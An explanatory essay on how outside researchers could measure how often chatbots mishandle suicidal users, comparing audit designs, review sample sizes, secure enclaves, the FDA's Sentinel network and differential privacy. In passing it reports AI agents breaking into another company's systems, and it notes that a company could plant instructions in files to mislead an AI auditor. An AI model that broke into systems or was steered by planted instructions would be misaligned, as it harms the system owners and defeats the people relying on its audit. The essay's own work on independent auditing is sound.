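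## How outsiders could measure harm in private conversations

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count how often AI systems encourage or fail to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when people in the US turn to these systems for support. The paper found no public source with complete figures for these conversations. After removing duplicates and general stories from incident reports, it was left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Yet it cites a survey in which 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week.

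Outsiders have four practical ways to examine the rest of these conversations, and each leaves the company less control than the one before.

| Design | Who writes the taxonomy | Who runs the detector | Where the conversations come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes its method and error rates | The company | The company | The company's records |
| Outsiders test the company's detector | The company for its rate, outsiders for the test | The company | Outsiders, for the test only |
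| Outsiders run their own detector inside the company's systems | Outsiders | Outsiders | The company's records |
| Users donate chats under a sampling plan | Outsiders | Outsiders | Users whom outsiders select |

### Publishing the method

In the first design, the company measures harm itself but publishes its taxonomy and its detector's prompt and error rates. It should also name the model and the threshold. Anthropic has done part of this for some of its studies.

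Reviewers have to read conversations from both flagged and unflagged users to estimate a detector's error rates. Suppose a company flags 0.15% of its weekly users for suicidal intent. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged users and find that 300 are real cases, so real cases among flagged users make up about 0.09% of all weekly users. They also check 30,000 unflagged users and find 3 real cases, which adds about 0.01%. The true rate under the company's definition is therefore about 0.10%, and the detector's sensitivity is about 90%. The company could publish all these numbers without revealing anyone's messages.

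Readers could then correct the rate for the detector's errors, and critics could see which harms the taxonomy leaves out. But the company would still choose the categories and the sample, and its reviewers would judge cases by its rules. It could also try several versions of the method and publish the most flattering result, unless it had committed to one version in advance.

### How many users reviewers have to check

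Reviewers could check a random sample of users, whether or not the detector flagged them. If the true rate is 0.15%, a sample of 10,000 users will contain about 15 cases. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly 0.08% to 0.25%, so the highest plausible rate is about three times the lowest. With 40,000 users and 60 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.11% to 0.19%.

Checking only flagged users takes much less work, but it measures precision and can't reveal missed cases. Finding no cases among unflagged users can also be falsely reassuring. If 0.1% of unflagged users were missed cases, reviewers who checked 3,000 of them would still have a 5% chance of finding none (0.999^3,000), so a rate that high remains plausible. By the rule of three, when *n* checks find no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

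In a product with a million weekly users, the published rate of 0.15% means the detector flags 1,500 people. At a miss rate of 0.1%, it could have missed about 1,000 more. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 0.01% would require checking about 30,000 users without finding a case. If each user's conversations take five minutes to read, the checks would take 2,500 hours and cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour.

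Reviewers can save some time by concentrating on users the detector almost flagged. Suppose a more sensitive detector picks out 20,000 of the unflagged users, and reviewers check 2,000 of them and find 40 cases. The full 20,000 should then contain about 400 cases. But the rule of three still applies to the users neither detector flagged, who probably include people who hint at suicide in unusual ways.

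### Testing the detector with hidden labels

In the second design, outsiders collect conversations, label them under their own definitions and keep the labels secret. The company runs its detector on the conversations and returns the flags, and the outsiders calculate how often the detector was right. The company's reviewers no longer decide what counts as a correct answer. If the outsiders include cases that the company's taxonomy leaves out, they can also see how many of those the detector misses.

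A small test can give a useful estimate of a detector's sensitivity, the share of harmful cases it catches. If the detector finds 120 of 200 hidden cases, its sensitivity on similar cases is probably between 53% and 67%. The main difficulty is getting realistic conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people who state a suicide plan but only 20% of those who hint at one. It will catch 76% of cases in a test where four in five are explicit, but 41% among real users if only three in ten are explicit. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risks in chatbot replies, similarly warns against assuming that a detector's probability scores will be as reliable on live traffic as they were in testing.

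The company should not see the conversations in advance either, because it could tune its detector to them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute placed a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its questions, and the institute couldn't see the inside of the model. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of questions, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

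A company could still cheat by returning better answers than its detector gave. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated something similar with 1,500 small classifiers. The simulated developer sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. An automated auditor given only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. It did better when it also had access to the classifier's raw scores and internal calculations.

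Outsiders might need to inspect the detector's internals, or use a secure enclave to confirm which program ran. They would also need proof that the same program, with the same threshold, produced the published rate. Even an honestly run test can't correct a company's choice of which users to include in that rate.

### How the FDA sends questions to the data

The third design has a precedent in Sentinel, a network that the FDA uses to study the safety of drugs and vaccines. Its data partners, mostly insurers and healthcare organisations, keep patients' records on their own computers and analyse them with programs that Sentinel sends.

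This works only if the records have the same format everywhere. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each partner converts its own data into a common data model, which sets out how to record diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and so on. The partner removes or masks details that directly identify patients. A standard program then checks for missing or contradictory data, and Sentinel's staff compare the results with the partner's previous delivery.

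When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre sends the partners a program, and they return the results. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* says that partners normally share only totals. If a question requires information about individual patients, they remove direct identifiers before sharing it.

In *The FDA Sentinel Common Data Model*, a talk to European regulators, Brown (2017) explained that the FDA decides how the common data model develops and when it changes, and that the partners should run each program without modifying it. A similar format for AI companies could set what counts as a conversation, a user and a week. The same program could then produce comparable rates for ChatGPT and Claude. The companies' own figures on emotional conversations aren't comparable.

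Sentinel's pilot proved useful for studying RotaTeq, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The maker of an earlier rotavirus vaccine had withdrawn it in 1999 because it was linked to intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction. A US study of about 310,000 first doses of RotaTeq found no significant increase in the condition, but couldn't rule out a risk of up to about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. After studies abroad raised concerns, the FDA began a larger study. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) used records from three data partners, covering 507,874 first doses.

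Hospital and billing codes identified 343 possible cases of intussusception. The team obtained medical records for 267 of them. Specialists who didn't know which infants had received the vaccine judged these cases using criteria from an outside body, the Brighton Collaboration, and confirmed only 124, or 46%. The team couldn't get records for the other 76 cases, 26 of them because the doctor or hospital refused. The codes' precision could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if none of those 76 cases were real, to 58%, if all of them were.

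Yih and colleagues then compared the first week after vaccination with a three-week period that began two weeks later. They found five confirmed cases in the first week after the first dose and three in the later period. Intussusception becomes more common as infants approach six months, so they adjusted for age and estimated that the risk was about nine times as high in the first week. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.2 to 39.

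The journal version, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, which is within the range the smaller US study couldn't rule out. The FDA approved a new label for RotaTeq based on the Sentinel result, according to BioCentury's *RotaTeq regulatory update* (2013).

The specialists read only records that the codes had flagged, so they couldn't tell how many cases the codes missed. As in the antidepressant trials, missed cases would probably have affected both sides of the comparison equally, so they mattered less than they would in measuring a chatbot's harm rate.

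A network's results also depend on whose records it holds. In 2012 the Sentinel Initiative reported that bleeding rates didn't appear to be higher among new users of the blood thinner Pradaxa than among new users of warfarin. A later study of Medicare patients found a higher rate of major gastrointestinal bleeding with Pradaxa, and the FDA suggested that differences in the patients' ages might explain the conflicting results. Outsiders studying chatbots could be similarly misled if a company's data left out teenagers' conversations or Temporary Chats.

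The insurers in Sentinel didn't make RotaTeq, so they had little reason to hide cases of intussusception. That advantage would be hard to copy, because OpenAI would be running outsiders' programs on records about its own product. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* also explains that, to start the network, the FDA had to persuade data holders to share voluntarily, which it did by letting them help create the system. AI companies might be less willing to share if the results could be used against them in court.

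### A trial with Dailymotion and LinkedIn

Outsiders have already tried a version of this design with companies' data about their own products. After a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content online. One of its projects tested software from the nonprofit OpenMined on the systems that recommend content on LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

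According to Beers and Toner, Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server and gave researchers made-up data for testing their code. The researchers proposed a question and sent the code they wanted to run. Dailymotion reviewed both, ran the code on the real data and returned the answer.

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* reports that four outside researchers used PySyft at the two companies before the project ended in November 2023. At LinkedIn, they could query about 70 million rows of data on the top-ranked posts in users' feeds, according to OpenDP, whose software helped protect users' privacy.

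Researchers studied Dailymotion and LinkedIn without seeing the underlying data. They found that Dailymotion didn't disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread content more evenly. These findings are modest, but Beers and Toner write that working without direct access to the data avoided a lengthy legal review.

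But the companies kept considerable control. They could refuse any question, and Beers and Toner suggest that the law may have to require companies to accept important research. They also leave it to future versions to add checks that would prevent a company from deleting records before an audit. And counting how often a system recommends a video is much simpler than deciding whether a message is suicidal.

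### Running an outside detector on chatbot conversations

If outsiders could use a system like this on a chatbot's records, the company would no longer control the taxonomy of harms or the detector. But it would still supply the conversations, and if it could block results as well as reject questions, it could keep an embarrassing rate of harm private. To prevent that, the company would need to agree to publication before anyone knew the results.

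Outsiders could check for missing records by planting some of their own. Suppose they had 50 test accounts describe suicidal plans, then looked for those conversations in the company's data. If the company had deleted a tenth of all suicidal conversations at random, there would be about a 0.5% chance that all 50 were still there. This check would fail if the company could recognise the test accounts.

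With two detectors, outsiders could also estimate how many cases both had missed. Suppose the company's detector finds 900 real cases and the outsiders' finds 1,000, with 600 cases found by both. The company's detector has caught 60% of the cases that the outsiders found. If it catches the same share of all cases, there are 1,500 in total (900 / 0.6). Together the detectors found 1,300 of them, so both missed 200. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

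The estimate will be too low if both detectors tend to catch the same people. If 800 people were in both groups, the formula would give only 1,125 cases. Such overlap is likely when both detectors are language models that recognise explicit statements but miss hints, so outsiders should still check a sample of users whom neither detector flagged.

To measure harm, outsiders probably need many conversations more than they need to see inside the chatbot. Goyal and colleagues trained automated auditors to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while access to the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were small artificial classifiers, but the same reasoning should apply to harm rates, which are also averages over many outputs.

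Companies could protect the inner workings of their models and still allow outsiders to measure harm, which would make an agreement easier. But outsiders would need enough time. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation in which three researchers spent six days examining OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At five minutes per user, a team that size could check about 1,700 users in six eight-hour days. At a rate of 0.15%, it would expect to find two or three cases.

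### Asking a random sample of users for their chats

The fourth design avoids the company's systems. Researchers would select people at random from the general population, find those who use chatbots, and ask them to donate their conversations from a fixed period. Existing studies of donated chats mostly recruited people who had already come to harm, so they couldn't estimate how common the harm was.

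The company would then have no say over how harms are defined and detected, which conversations are sampled or what is published. Researchers could also apply the same definitions to each person's conversations across every chatbot they used. This could reveal people who switch products during a crisis, which no single company can see.

People would choose whether to donate their chats, and those with the most distressing conversations might be the least willing. Suppose 0.15% of users are suicidal, and 10% of them agree to donate, compared with 20% of other users. Only about 0.075% of donors would be suicidal, half the true rate. Inviting more people wouldn't help, because the larger sample would have the same bias. Researchers would also miss conversations that people had deleted or held in a mode that doesn't save them.

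Researchers could reduce the bias caused by people refusing to donate their conversations by asking everyone they invite, including those who refuse, whether they have ever told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. If 2% of donors and 4% of those who refused said yes, the researchers would know that their sample understated the problem and could give more weight to the donors who had said yes. This would work only if people answered honestly and if, among those who said yes, the people who refused had conversations similar to the donors'.

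### Who reads the text, and with whose consent

All four designs need someone to read at least a few conversations, because outsiders can't know a detector's error rates without checking its decisions. OpenMined's software can stop researchers from seeing private data, but a person who checks whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts has to read it. So companies can still reasonably object on privacy grounds, though the objection is weaker than it used to be.

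Users who accept a chatbot's terms may allow the company to analyse their conversations, but they may not expect an outside clinician to read them. A company could ask for separate permission, but this creates the same bias as donation. Letting people opt out would create less bias. If 20% of users opted out and they were twice as likely to be suicidal as the rest, a true rate of 0.15% would appear as 0.125%. But an opt-out is weaker consent, and seems easier to justify for a detector that releases only totals than for human readers. Neither approach gets consent from the friends and relatives whom users write about.

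*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* suggests applying detectors only to the chatbot's replies, to limit the use of what people wrote. This could work for some unsafe replies, such as instructions for self-harm. It can't count suicidal users, and some replies can't be judged without the rest of the conversation. For example, "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless in a conversation about dinner but not in one about suicide.

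Language models could do most of the reading. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a model reads people's AI data inside secure hardware and only protected totals come out. Outsiders can check the system's privacy protections without the company's cooperation. But the company still writes the question the model answers, so the measurement isn't independent. If outsiders wrote the question, the system could support the third design.

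*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI auditor inspect private files in secure hardware and give outsiders only yes-or-no answers, which limits how much can leak. According to the paper, attackers can sometimes use the hardware's timing or power use to infer what it is processing. A company could also plant instructions in the files to mislead the auditor, but it would have to do so before the audit began.

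A model can't entirely replace human readers, because someone still has to check how often it is wrong. Good results on one kind of case may not carry over to another. When Goyal and colleagues trained automated lie detectors with as much data and access as the experiment allowed, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that recognises explicit suicide plans could do just as badly on a new kind of delusion. People would therefore have to keep checking new samples, with names removed and without seeing what the detector had decided. The samples could come from users who had agreed to this.

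### What differential privacy costs

Totals can also reveal private information. If a company reports 16 suicidal users in a small town one day and 15 after a particular person closes their account, anyone who knows about the closure can work out that this person was one of the 16. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to each total. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon, or about 2.7 when epsilon is 1. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but requires more noise.

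When counting users, the standard method adds noise that shifts the count by at most about 3/epsilon 95% of the time. With an epsilon of 1, a count of 1,500 suicidal users would usually be off by no more than 3, which hardly matters. An error of 3 would matter more in a random sample of 10,000 users with 15 cases, but it would still be smaller than the sampling error.

Each answer researchers get reveals a little more about the same people, so the companies in the Christchurch Call trial set a total "privacy budget" for all the questions. If 20 harm categories share a budget of 1 equally, each gets an epsilon of 0.05, and its count could be off by about 60. That error is only 4% of a category with 1,500 cases, but four times the size of a category with 15. A tight budget can therefore hide rare harms, as Clio's minimum group size can. Whoever sets the budget helps decide which harms outsiders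 can measure, and in the trial that was the companies.

Counting messages is also difficult because one person can send thousands. The system has to either limit how many of each person's messages it counts or add enough noise to hide the heaviest user. In the Stanford-led study of people whom chatbots had harmed, the 19 participants' chats averaged about 20,600 messages per participant. A limit of 50 per person would leave out more than 99% of those messages. Researchers could avoid this by having the detector read each person's full history and count that person once.
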